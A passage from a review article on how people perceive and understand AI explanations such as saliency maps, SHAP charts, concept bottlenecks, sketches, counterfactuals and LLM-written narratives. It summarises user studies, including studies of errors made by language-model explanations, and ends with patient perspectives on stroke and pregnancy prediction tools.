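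### Legibility, comprehension, confidence and trust

Labarta and colleagues describe how people read explanations in a model called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations). It has three stages, each of which depends on a property of the display:

- **Perception** depends on legibility. The reader sees a red area in the middle of a photograph.
- **Comprehension** depends on readability. The reader works out that red marks the strongest influence and that it covers the body of a fish.
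- **Interpretation** depends on interpretability. The reader concludes that the classifier mainly used the body to recognise the fish as a tench.

CUE uses "comprehension" in a narrow sense. To say correctly what a picture shows about the model, a reader must also complete the third stage, which requires knowledge of the explanation method, the model, its data, and the display's colours or axes. A radiologist with expert knowledge of lungs may not know these things.

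Confidence, which is how sure readers feel about their own answers, and trust, which is their willingness to rely on the model, are also distinct. A patient might see a red patch clearly, misread it as the outline of a tumour, feel certain of that reading and still not trust the model. A single question such as "Was this explanation helpful?" can't measure each of these responses separately.

To test CUE, Labarta and colleagues recruited 455 people online in March 2025, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each participant looked at 16 images with heatmaps and decided whether the classifier's predictions were correct. They also rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could use the heatmap. Everyone saw three colour scales: blue-white-red, a softer version called Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

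Average accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, while average confidence was 73%. Most participants claimed at least intermediate experience with AI explanations. Participants seem to have hardly distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones. If "positive" in the detailed scores means that a participant accepted the prediction, as it probably does, participants accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones.

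People with visual impairments were no less accurate than the others, but they felt less confident and found the task harder. The Cividis color scale did not close this gap. On a measure where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone without an impairment gave a better rating than everyone with one, the gap in efficiency ratings was 0.25 with blue-white-red, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm. The group with impairments was small and varied, so these figures don't show which color scale is best for a particular condition.

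Labarta and colleagues interpret the results as support for CUE because the colours affected how people experienced the heatmaps. But they used confidence to measure comprehension, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Everyone's accuracy was close to chance, so a less legible heatmap could hardly have made their answers worse. The study therefore links colour to effort and confidence but does not show whether better colours help people understand a model.

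Drawing style can also change people's judgements of a map. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, displayed Grad-CAM results as heatmaps, contour lines and masks that mark each pixel as in or out. They asked people whether the marked area matched an object in the photograph. The answers depended on the style, so a developer can change how plausible an attribution looks without changing the attribution itself. People were also more willing to accept a map that spilled over the object's edges than one that covered too little of it.

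### Labels that nobody can read

For speakers of some languages, a chart can fail at the first stage of CUE. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) examined SHAP and LIME charts with labels in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are written from right to left. The labels were words that had influenced models that detect hate speech or offensive language. The calculated values were correct, but the plotting software drew the labels backwards. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, it also failed to join letters that should connect, so the result was roughly like printing "smoker" as "r e k o m s".

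Zia and Malik drew 200 labels in each language and read them back with text-recognition software. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-letter corrections needed to recover the original word, divided by the word's length. A rate of 0 means a perfect match.

| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Matplotlib 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 |
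| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.147 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.344 |

Version 3.11.0 of Matplotlib, the plotting package that draws these charts, was released in June 2026 and fixed most of the problem. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu largely come from the text-recognition software. Many installations still had an older version of Matplotlib when Zia and Malik wrote. The update also broke a popular workaround. If developers had already corrected the word order themselves, Matplotlib now reversed their labels a second time, without an error message.

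No human readers took part in the study, and the error rate may overstate how much a person would fail to understand. Reversing the letters of "smoker" gives an error rate of 1, the same as replacing every letter, but a patient reader could still work out the word. Even when the labels are correct, the charts run from left to right, so an Arabic speaker, who reads from right to left, reaches a bar chart's label last.

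### Six charts of an unfair loan model

In the largest of these reader studies, Kaufman and colleagues collected answers from 818 people. Most had little or no knowledge of machine learning, although 22 called themselves experts. The researchers showed each of 438 participants one of the six charts described earlier, and the rest took part in follow-up experiments.

All participants saw seven scenarios in which a model recommended whether to give someone a loan, based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One scenario showed a man and a woman with the same age, education, occupation and working hours who received different recommendations.

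The researchers measured comprehension by asking participants what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards each decision. They measured perceived bias with questions about fairness and unsuitable features. Their measure of trust combined how accurate participants thought the model and its data were with how willing they were to let the model decide about themselves and others.

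| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The columns use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column. The four charts that show each feature's contribution directly scored much higher on comprehension than the other two. This comparison is partly unfair to ceteris-paribus profiles, which are not meant to rank features, because one question required readers to estimate a ranking from the shapes of the lines.

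Participants were poor judges of their own comprehension. Their ratings of how well they understood the model had a correlation of 0.33 with their scores, so the ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

People who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers then estimated how much of this relationship ran through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

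$$0.27\times(-2.35)\approx-0.63$$

After the researchers allowed for perceived bias, comprehension had almost no relationship with trust (0.05 points, which could easily be chance). This fits the idea that clearer charts lowered trust by helping readers notice the model's bias. But people already suspicious of AI might also have read the charts more carefully, so the researchers ran three experiments.

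### Why lower trust was the right response

In each experiment, Kaufman and colleagues compared two groups that saw almost the same display. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
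|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fair model instead of biased model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| More complicated display of the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The exact values made the biased model easier to understand, and people then saw more bias and trusted it less. This was the right response because the model treated men and women differently. A chart that had kept trust high would have encouraged people to rely on unfair recommendations.

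The researchers also trained a fair model to recommend loans at similar rates for men and women, and for older and younger people. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the original. People who saw the fair model with the same clear display trusted it more, as they should have, which shows that clear charts don't simply make people suspicious. However, some participants thought that even the fair model discriminated when they saw sex or age among its features.

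More worryingly, in the last experiment, adding ceteris-paribus graphs that appeared when readers hovered over a feature made the bias less noticeable than in a stripped-down display, although the model was just as biased. Trust rose while comprehension scores barely changed. Such a design could make an unfair product look better, whether or not the company intended it.

Participants also trusted the model more when they expected it to approve them, or when they expected a refusal and agreed with it. This difference had a Cohen's d of 1.26, nearly five times the effect of adding exact values. The researchers did not experimentally vary these expectations and opinions, so part of the difference could come from people who already liked the model expecting a good result from it.

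All these effects are on the trust that participants reported. Participants did not have to accept or reject recommendations with real consequences, so the study can't show whether a clearer chart would help people rely on the AI appropriately.

### What people could do with saliency maps

Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in an experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant worked with one method. For each of 12 types of object, they saw three photographs with saliency maps, then estimated how often the classifier recognised that type correctly. They also predicted which of six more photographs the classifier would get right.

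| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the classifier, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the maps, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| First places on seven mathematical scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Participants estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM. They also made fewer wrong predictions with it than with LIME, but its advantage over guided backpropagation on that task could be due to chance. The differences in trust and satisfaction were too small to support a conclusion. Every group saw maps, so the study can't show whether any of the methods was better than no explanation. About 96% of participants felt they had learned how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier, and all had passed a short test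 on the maps, but participants were wrong about more than a third of the photographs.

Developers would like to replace studies with readers with mathematical scores because they can compute the scores for thousands of images. In this experiment, the scores would have led them to choose guided backpropagation, which failed the original randomisation test. Kares and colleagues also checked whether maps with better scores led to better estimates of accuracy. Of 21 comparisons (seven scores for each of three methods), 12 gave a statistically clear result. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in seven.

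With Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates from saliency maps that changed more when the photograph changed slightly, although a good map is supposed to stay much the same. Only two scores, the deletion test and the share of the highlighting that falls on the object, had clear results that all went in the expected direction. Each comparison used only 12 types of object, so some results may reflect which objects were easy to judge, but these scores still cannot safely replace asking readers.

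Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested whether saliency maps help people recognise a biased face-recognition model. They trained a fair model on a balanced set of artificial faces, and two biased models on sets in which either all the light-skinned or all the dark-skinned faces looked straight ahead. Forty participants each compared maps from different models in 32 trials.

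Participants chose the fair model over the model with the restricted dark-skinned faces 52.8% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. They chose the model with the restricted light-skinned faces over the fair model 58.1% of the time. Guessing would be unlikely to produce a result this far from 50% (p = 0.005), but the test treats choices as independent even though each person made many. Participants' confidence did not reliably follow the fairness of the models either.

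Wazzan and colleagues tested heatmaps on a practical task using TraffickCam, a search tool that helps analysts fight human trafficking by identifying hotel rooms in photographs. They randomly assigned 54 people to use the tool with or without optional heatmaps. Participants scored 1 if they listed the correct hotel first, 0.5 if they listed it second, and 0 if they left it out.

| Result | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
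|---|---|---|
| Score on easy searches | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Score on hard searches | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Time on hard searches | 162 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Confidence on hard searches, out of 5 | 3.28 | 3.03 |

None of these differences was statistically clear. The easy searches left almost no room for improvement, and the final comparison included only 26 people without heatmaps and 19 with them, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also removed seven people who never opened a heatmap, which weakens the random assignment.

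Knowledge of AI made more difference than the heatmaps did. Participants who could explain how image search works did better on hard searches and opened heatmaps about half as often as the others. Several used them to check a match they had already found. Among these more knowledgeable participants, those in the heatmap group were less confident (a median of 3 instead of 4) but performed no worse.

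The heatmaps may still have taught people something about the software. Fewer participants in the heatmap group gave vague or confused descriptions of how it worked, and more mentioned that it calculates similarity. But this slightly better understanding did not noticeably help them find the hotel.

### Why the results differ

Mixed results like these are normal. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps from 52 publications and found that the maps sometimes helped, but often had no effect or made people perform worse. The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little influence. The journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), emphasises the AI's accuracy instead.

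A simple calculation shows why accuracy can matter so much. Suppose people have to decide whether an X-ray shows a disease, and an AI suggests yes or no. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and people follow its suggestion with probability $a$, whether or not it is right, their own accuracy is:

$$\text{accuracy}=pa+(1-p)(1-a)$$

Now suppose that heatmaps make the AI more convincing and raise $a$ from 70% to 80%.

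| AI accuracy | People's accuracy without heatmaps | People's accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 38% |

The heatmaps appear to help in one study, do nothing in another and cause harm in a third. In all three, readers trusted the AI more but got no better at telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones. Overall accuracy alone would not show this, so researchers need to report results separately for correct and incorrect AI outputs.

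A pattern in Müller's review fits this calculation. Saliency maps usually helped people classify images themselves only when the AI was correct, and usually helped them judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, only when it was wrong. A likely reason is that a map can show that an answer came from an unexpected part of the image. If a classifier is given a photograph of a beagle on a lawn and the map highlights the lawn, a reader may guess that the classifier will answer "grass".

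The kind of information a task requires also matters. In the loan study, the source of the bias had its own bar, labeled "sex". In the face-recognition study, the bias came from the poses in the training data, which don't correspond to any part of a face. As Müller points out, a saliency map can show which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them. This difference in what the pictures could show probably explains much of the difference in results, although the two studies also used different models, displays and questions.

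Studies also compare the maps with different baselines, such as the same AI without an explanation, another type of map, or random guessing. A map can be better than another map and still be no better than having no map. Müller found too little evidence to say how much a reader's expertise changes the results.

Finally, researchers measure different outcomes. Kaufman and colleagues asked questions that readers could mostly answer from the chart itself, and results differed greatly between displays. Kares and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's performance on new photographs, which requires a further inference, and results differed only slightly between methods. If Kares and colleagues had asked only about trust and satisfaction, they would have found no difference between the methods and little sign that people were struggling.

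## Ways to make explanations readable, and what each costs

Some designers have tried to help readers who struggle with heatmaps and SHAP charts by replacing the coloured pixels with named signs, sketches or comparable cases. Others keep the chart and add text or reveal it in stages. Each method makes part of the display easier to read by simplifying the model's calculation or adding something to it.

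### Named signs instead of pixels

A saliency map shows where the evidence for a model's prediction is in an image, but doesn't name that evidence. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that does. Its first part predicts a short list of signs that people already use, and its second part predicts the label from those signs. For skin cancer, the signs could be the ABCD criteria for melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a large diameter. A patient would then read "asymmetric, irregular border, wider than 6 mm" instead of looking at a red patch on a saliency map.

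To train the first part, developers need the right answer for every sign in every training image, as well as the diagnosis. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, had 11,720 photographs of skin lesions with diagnoses but no ABCD labels. Instead of asking dermatologists to label them, they calculated the signs from the photographs. One of their formulas for an irregular border compares the lesion with a circle:

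$$\frac{P^2}{4\pi A}$$

Here $P$ is the length of the lesion's outline and $A$ is its area. A circle scores 1 and a ragged shape scores more. But a smooth oval three times as long as it is wide scores about 1.5, so the "irregular border" sign can partly measure how elongated a lesion is. The full criteria include a fifth sign, evolution, or change over time. Zhang and colleagues omitted it because a single photograph cannot show it, so the explanation would not mention recent growth in a patient's mole.

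Even with good labels, unlabeled information can reach the second part of the network, which researchers call leakage. Suppose surgeons have drawn pen marks beside many of the melanomas in the training images. The first part might give asymmetry a value of 0.90 for an asymmetric lesion without a pen mark and 0.99 for one with a mark. The screen shows "asymmetric" in both cases, but the second part can learn that values above 0.95 usually mean melanoma. If a doctor then confirms that an unmarked lesion is asymmetric by setting the value to 1, the model will wrongly flag it as melanoma. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections by hand can lower accuracy in this way.

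*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind of leakage as follows:

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

$C_i$ is the true value of a sign, $\hat{C}_i$ is the network's representation of it, and $Y$ is the diagnosis label. $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The network's representation of the sign therefore reveals more about the diagnosis than the sign's true value does.

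A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each sign with a list of numbers instead of a single one. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its signs. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Rounding every sign to yes or no blocks the leak in the pen-mark example, since 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. The model loses accuracy if the named signs do not contain enough information for the diagnosis. Some developers therefore add a bypass that carries unnamed information straight to the second part, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that such models can perform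 much worse without it. With the bypass, the list of signs looks complete but is only part of the explanation.

### Sketches

A list of signs doesn't show where they are in the image. SketchXplain, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, draws them as a few curved lines. For a photograph of a face, it works as follows:

1. A concept bottleneck model predicts which facial muscle movements are present, such as a raised inner eyebrow or a dropped jaw, and uses them to predict one of six expressions.
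2. Grad-CAM produces a saliency map for each movement. The software combines the maps, giving more weight to movements that mattered more for the predicted expression.
3. A separate network converts the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the combined map fades the lines in less important areas.
4. The software samples points from the remaining lines and uses them to place the first strokes. The sketches in the main studies had 24.
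5. It adjusts the strokes 1,000 times, which takes about ten seconds.

The last step minimises this quantity:

$$L=-\cos(z_s,z_x)-0.1\cos(z_s,z_y)+0.01\,\kappa$$

CLIP, a network that can compare pictures with text, produces the lists of numbers $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$, which represent the sketch, the photograph and the name of the predicted expression. The cosine measures how similar two lists are, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The software therefore rewards smooth strokes that resemble both the photograph and the prediction.

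The term for the prediction could make a wrong answer look more convincing. If the classifier mistakes a grimace for a smile, the software pulls the sketch slightly towards a smile, although it drops this term for the last 30% of the adjustments. Zhang and colleagues state that the drawing process uses extra steps to "rationalize beyond the scope of the original prediction model". They call the sketches faithful to the input and the prediction, which is a weaker claim than saying that the sketches show how the model got from one to the other.

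The researchers first asked 19 people aged 19 to 25 to identify expressions from different displays while thinking aloud. Participants generally found saliency maps unhelpful without the photograph underneath. Some noticed wrinkles in the sketches that they had missed in the photograph, though one complained that the sketch did not show where the person was looking.

In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues recruited 466 people, but only 176 passed the screening questions, so the results describe people who were already good at reading such displays. Participants saw each display for a fraction of a second and chose one of the six expressions. At the shortest duration, 33 milliseconds, they matched the classifier's label more often with a sketch than with the photograph (p = 0.007). But a plain outline of the face, which did not use the classifier's reasons, also did better than the photograph.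 When participants had more time, the photograph worked best, and sketches were the best of the displays without the full photograph for recalling the relevant muscle movements.

These results show that sketches communicate an expression quickly. Participants had to name the expression the picture conveyed, not judge whether the classifier was right. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether sketches help people catch errors, which they acknowledge matters for preventing over-reliance.

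For skin lesions, the researchers based the sketches on the ABCD signs and did not steer them towards the predicted label, because CLIP had not been trained on medical images. Ten people without clinical training each looked at 15 to 20 lesions with sketches, saliency maps or other displays laid over the photographs. They preferred line drawings to saliency maps, whose blurred edges hid the lesion's true border. One participant found the sketches slower to understand than a simple outline.

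Participants also mistook features of the drawing for features of the skin. CLIPasso, an earlier sketching method, drew a line across one lesion, and a participant suggested that the lesion might be asymmetric because the drawing cut it in half. Another took the gaps between SketchXplain's strokes as confirmation of an irregular border, although gaps can appear because the software has a limited number of strokes. The study reports participants' comments but not how many diagnoses were correct, so it is weak evidence that sketches help laypeople diagnose melanoma.

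### Similar past cases

A display can also show earlier cases that resemble the new one, such as three photographs of moles with known diagnoses. Software usually finds them by comparing numbers that the network calculates for each image, such as the 1,024 averages that DenseNet-121 produces for an X-ray. This needs no extra labels, and readers can compare the pictures for themselves. But somebody has to define "similar", and the definition can change which cases appear.

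Suppose a 30-year-old who earns €30,000 applies for a loan. One past applicant was 60 and earned €30,100, and another was 31 and earned €31,000. If the software adds up the differences in age and income, the 60-year-old is closer, with a total of 130 against 1,001. If it counts ten years of age as equal to €5,000 of income, the totals become 3.02 and 0.30, and the 31-year-old is much closer. The applicant sees only the chosen case. Another drawback with medical images is that the display shows one patient's data to another.

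In *Developing an explainable artificial intelligence tool for training novices*, Barigye tested whether examples help people learn to classify pictures of skin conditions. He randomly assigned 219 people to see similar examples, prototypes (typical cases of each condition), saliency maps, text from ChatGPT or no explanation. Neither accuracy nor response time differed clearly between the groups. Participants' accuracy remained low, but their confidence rose, even after they saw how poorly participants had done overall.

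### The smallest change that would alter the decision

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), each counterfactual appears as a table with the person's real values beside the altered ones, the changes highlighted and a short description underneath. Software looks for the altered case $x'$ that is closest to the real case $x$ and gets the other decision:

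$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')\ge t$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $t$ is the score needed for approval, and $d$ is the distance between the two cases.

Suppose a bank approves loans that score at least 100 on this formula, with income and savings in thousands of euros:

$$\text{score}=2\times\text{income}+3\times\text{savings}+5\times\text{years in current job}$$

An applicant earns €30,000, has €4,000 in savings and started her job two years ago. Her score is 60 + 12 + 10 = 82, which is 18 points too low, so the bank refuses the loan. The bank could truthfully tell her, "You would have got the loan with €6,000 more in savings," but saving more is only one way to gain those 18 points.

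| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| €6,000 more in savings | 18 |
| €9,000 more income | 18 |
| €3,000 more income and €4,000 more in savings | 6 + 12 = 18 |
| Two more years in the job and €4,000 more income | 10 + 8 = 18 |

There are countless other combinations, and which one is smallest depends on how the changes are measured. In euros, the change in savings is smaller than the change in income. But a developer may prefer to measure each change against how much applicants typically differ. If incomes typically differ by €15,000 and savings by €5,000, the change in income is 0.6 of a typical difference and the change in savings is 1.2, so the change in income is smaller.

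Software that always picks the closest case may also disappoint applicants. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which standard measures such as closeness did not match what people preferred. The researchers then interviewed 43 people and built a model of user preferences, which predicted the preferred option 84% of the time. Using such a model to choose explanations could produce more practical advice, but the change an applicant prefers may have little to do with why the bank refused.

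The choice matters even more to somebody who wants to challenge the decision. If the applicant suspects discrimination, learning that a man with the same record would have got the loan might give her evidence, but advice about savings would not. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can produce a single counterfactual sufficient for contesting a decision, and favours letting people request several. But people need enough background knowledge to recognise useful evidence, and repeated answers can put privacy at risk.

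### Text beside the chart

The remedies so far replace the heatmap or SHAP chart, but developers can also keep it and have a language model explain it in words. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that does this for SHAP bar charts and waterfall plots. The package sends GPT-4o the chart and the SHAP values, along with optional descriptions of the features and the model's purpose. The developer also chooses a language and specifies whether the reader is an expert.

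They tested it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Only seven people, five laypeople and two doctors, rated how understandable the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Display | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with text from a simple ChatGPT prompt | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with ContextualSHAP text | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The laypeople's average rating rose by 1.73 points and the doctors' by 0.95. Even with the best text, the laypeople's rating only reached the doctors' starting level. The doctors wanted short explanations and saw little difference between the two kinds of text. These are early indications because there were so few participants, and nobody tested whether they understood the chart correctly.

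*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which 128 people saw charts from seven scenarios with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised their self-rated understanding by 0.35 points out of 5 and their trust by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. But people were right to trust the biased loan model less once they understood it, so a rise in trust alone doesn't show that the text helps.

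There is also some evidence that narratives improve actual comprehension. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Martens and colleagues found in 2025 that people usually did much better on an objective measure of how well they understood a model's reasoning when they read a narrative instead of raw SHAP output. General users also found the narrative more convincing in 93% of cases. The narratives did not change how often people agreed with the AI.

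Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They generated explanations of a model that forecasts a household's electricity use, then tested them on five tasks with two language models standing in for readers. In one task, the language models estimated how far off a forecast was. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with the explanation added, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the study, adding text raised their stated confidence whatever it contained, and they became worse at spotting unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs. Human readers might react differently, but the result is a good reason to test them on such cases.

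### When the text contradicts the chart

Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction, which SHAP labels $E[f(X)]$, with the patient's own prediction, $f(x)$. In the earlier heart disease example, ChatGPT would then tell a patient with a predicted risk of 34% that the risk was 10%. Dwiyanti and colleagues added instructions for the language model that define the symbols and state that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

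Generated text can also contain claims that have no basis in the chart. In an example from Dwiyanti and colleagues, the text attributes a patient's high level of the enzyme GGT to liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The data included blood tests and basic facts such as age and sex, but nothing about drinking. A doctor might find the remark reasonable, but a patient could think the AI had detected a drinking problem.

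In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens measured such errors in explanations written by five language models. They used 400 cases, drawn from four datasets, in which a model's prediction led to an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. Each language model received the person's record and the SHAP values of the three most important features, then wrote an explanation for that person. Another language model extracted the claims for comparison with the original numbers. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

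| Language model | Correct feature values | Correct direction of influence | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These percentages are per feature, so the share of explanations with every direction right is lower. If errors were independent, all three directions would be right in about 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations and 36% of GPT-4o mini's.

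Most errors about whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant sounded sensible. In 86% of them, the text gave something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. For example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour in the German credit data, which a reader would hardly expect, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. A non-expert is unlikely to notice such a mistake, because it fits common sense better than the chart does.

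Some groups received more false explanations than others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience was favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the explanations gave the right direction for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding sex from the language model would not fix this, because the error depends on work experience.

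Hiding such facts did make some explanations more complete. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the race of law school applicants, it more often assured non-white applicants that race had played no role, which took up space in a text limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when race was visible and 28.0% when it was hidden.

Software can catch many of these mistakes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) deliberately started with the worst of four sets of explanations, in which 31 of 100 contradicted the SHAP values. One language model extracted each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, ordinary code compared these with the SHAP table, and another language model rewrote the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, three faulty explanations remained after three rounds.

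The count comes from the same checker that guided the corrections, and He and Martens found that it sometimes flagged correct text. It checks only rank, direction and value, so it would not flag the remark about alcohol, and it cannot detect a SHAP chart that misrepresents the model. When He and Martens added a step to make the text flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

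### A summary first, with details on request

Layered displays start with a short summary and let readers open more detail. The heart patient's first screen might read, "Your predicted risk is 34%, mainly because of your age and smoking." A second screen could show the waterfall plot, and a third could describe the reference population. This order spares most patients the chart, but it also hides the reference population, which changes what the summary means. The patient's age raised the prediction compared with the general population but slightly lowered it compared with older people, so the first screen should include the words "compared with the general population."

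Readers may never open the other screens. In the hotel study, seven people never opened a heatmap. Extra detail can also distract those who do look, as the pop-up graphs did in the loan study. Other systems let people ask questions in a chat. Truss and colleagues cite evidence that this can improve performance on tasks, but they note that such systems assume users know what to ask.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes placing a card beside a counterfactual to state how people can validly interpret it. An applicant told she needs a higher account balance will naturally assume that an even higher one would also be enough, and may assume that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions can be false for a complex model.

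For the bank's simple formula, a card might read, "More savings never lower your score. The €6,000 figure assumes you stay in your job. If you change jobs, you will need about €9,300." If the applicant changed jobs, she would lose her 10 points for two years of work and have to make up 28 points instead of 18. Anyone can check this card with a calculator. For a neural network, a specialist would have to show that extra savings never lower the score, which is much harder than finding one case in which they raise it.

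### Choosing what to leave out

All these remedies require somebody to decide which parts of the model's behaviour to leave out. Van den Bulck and colleagues, for example, gave the language models each person's record but SHAP values for only the three most important features. In a third of the cases about Portuguese school students, all three features pushed the prediction towards passing, yet the decision was to assign remedial classes. These values therefore did not explain the decision, and two of the language models wrongly presented strengths as weaknesses. One text mentioned past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class.

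The cut-off probably explains this. The researchers had set it at a 10% risk of failing, partly to get enough cases to study. For example, the average predicted risk might be 20%. If a student's three main features lower that by 7 percentage points and frequent absences raise it by 1 point, the student's predicted risk is 14%, which is below average but still above the cut-off.

A developer could truthfully write, "Your absences counted against you," or "Your risk is below average, but the school assigns classes to everyone above 10%." The first suggests that the student should change something, although the risk would still be 13% without the absences. The second makes clear that the decision depends on where the school set its cut-off. Comparing the statements automatically with the SHAP table would not show which is better, so somebody who understands both SHAP and the cut-off has to choose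 one and check that the student will not misunderstand it.

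## What patients need from an explanation

People who leave hospital after a stroke want to know how well they will recover, and doctors often can't tell them. In *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model*, Allaart, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a prediction model could help at a Dutch hospital. In April and May 2022 they held three discussion groups with a total of nine patients and four carers, and three with a total of eight health professionals. The patients ranged in age from their early forties to over 80.

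Participants saw mock-ups with predictions of how well two fictional patients would function after three months and how long they would stay in a rehabilitation centre. One version used short text and named only the most important factors. The other used circle and bar charts, with a red or green bar to show how much each factor made the outcome more or less likely.

The professionals found the displays quite clear, and most thought patients would understand them with some explanation. But several patients and carers struggled with the meaning and the medical terms even after a second explanation, and one patient said he had lacked the concentration to read since his stroke. Most participants understood the charts after looking at them a little longer, but they still wanted simple text or somebody with medical training to guide them.

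Most participants preferred the version with more charts. The professionals liked it too but expected patients to prefer the text. A few patients objected to the coloured bars because the bars held too much information and showed factors that nobody could change. The study collected opinions from a small group and did not test comprehension, so it can't show what share of patients would misread the bars. It does suggest that professionals are poor judges of whether patients understand. The professionals told the researchers that patients always say they understand, even when they don't.

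Many patients were afraid of having another stroke and asked how likely it was. The model also did not predict this, so even a clear explanation of its output would not have answered their question. The professionals thought such a prediction was unnecessary because patients get preventive medication anyway.

Allaart and colleagues concluded that the display should be for professionals, who can explain the prediction to patients. They removed the definitions of familiar medical abbreviations from the final version, which makes it even harder for a patient to read alone. They then sent a questionnaire to 16 professionals, and nine replied. Their average rating was 4.0 out of 5 for the statement that it was important to use the model to inform patients better, but only 3.4 for the statement that patients would be better informed.

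### When, where and from whom

In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth. They also interviewed eight health professionals and either eight or ten developers (the paper gives both numbers). Patients and professionals saw a mock-up about Cynthia, a fictional woman who was 35 weeks pregnant. It showed her risk of depression after childbirth on a number line, with preventive treatment recommended above 30%.

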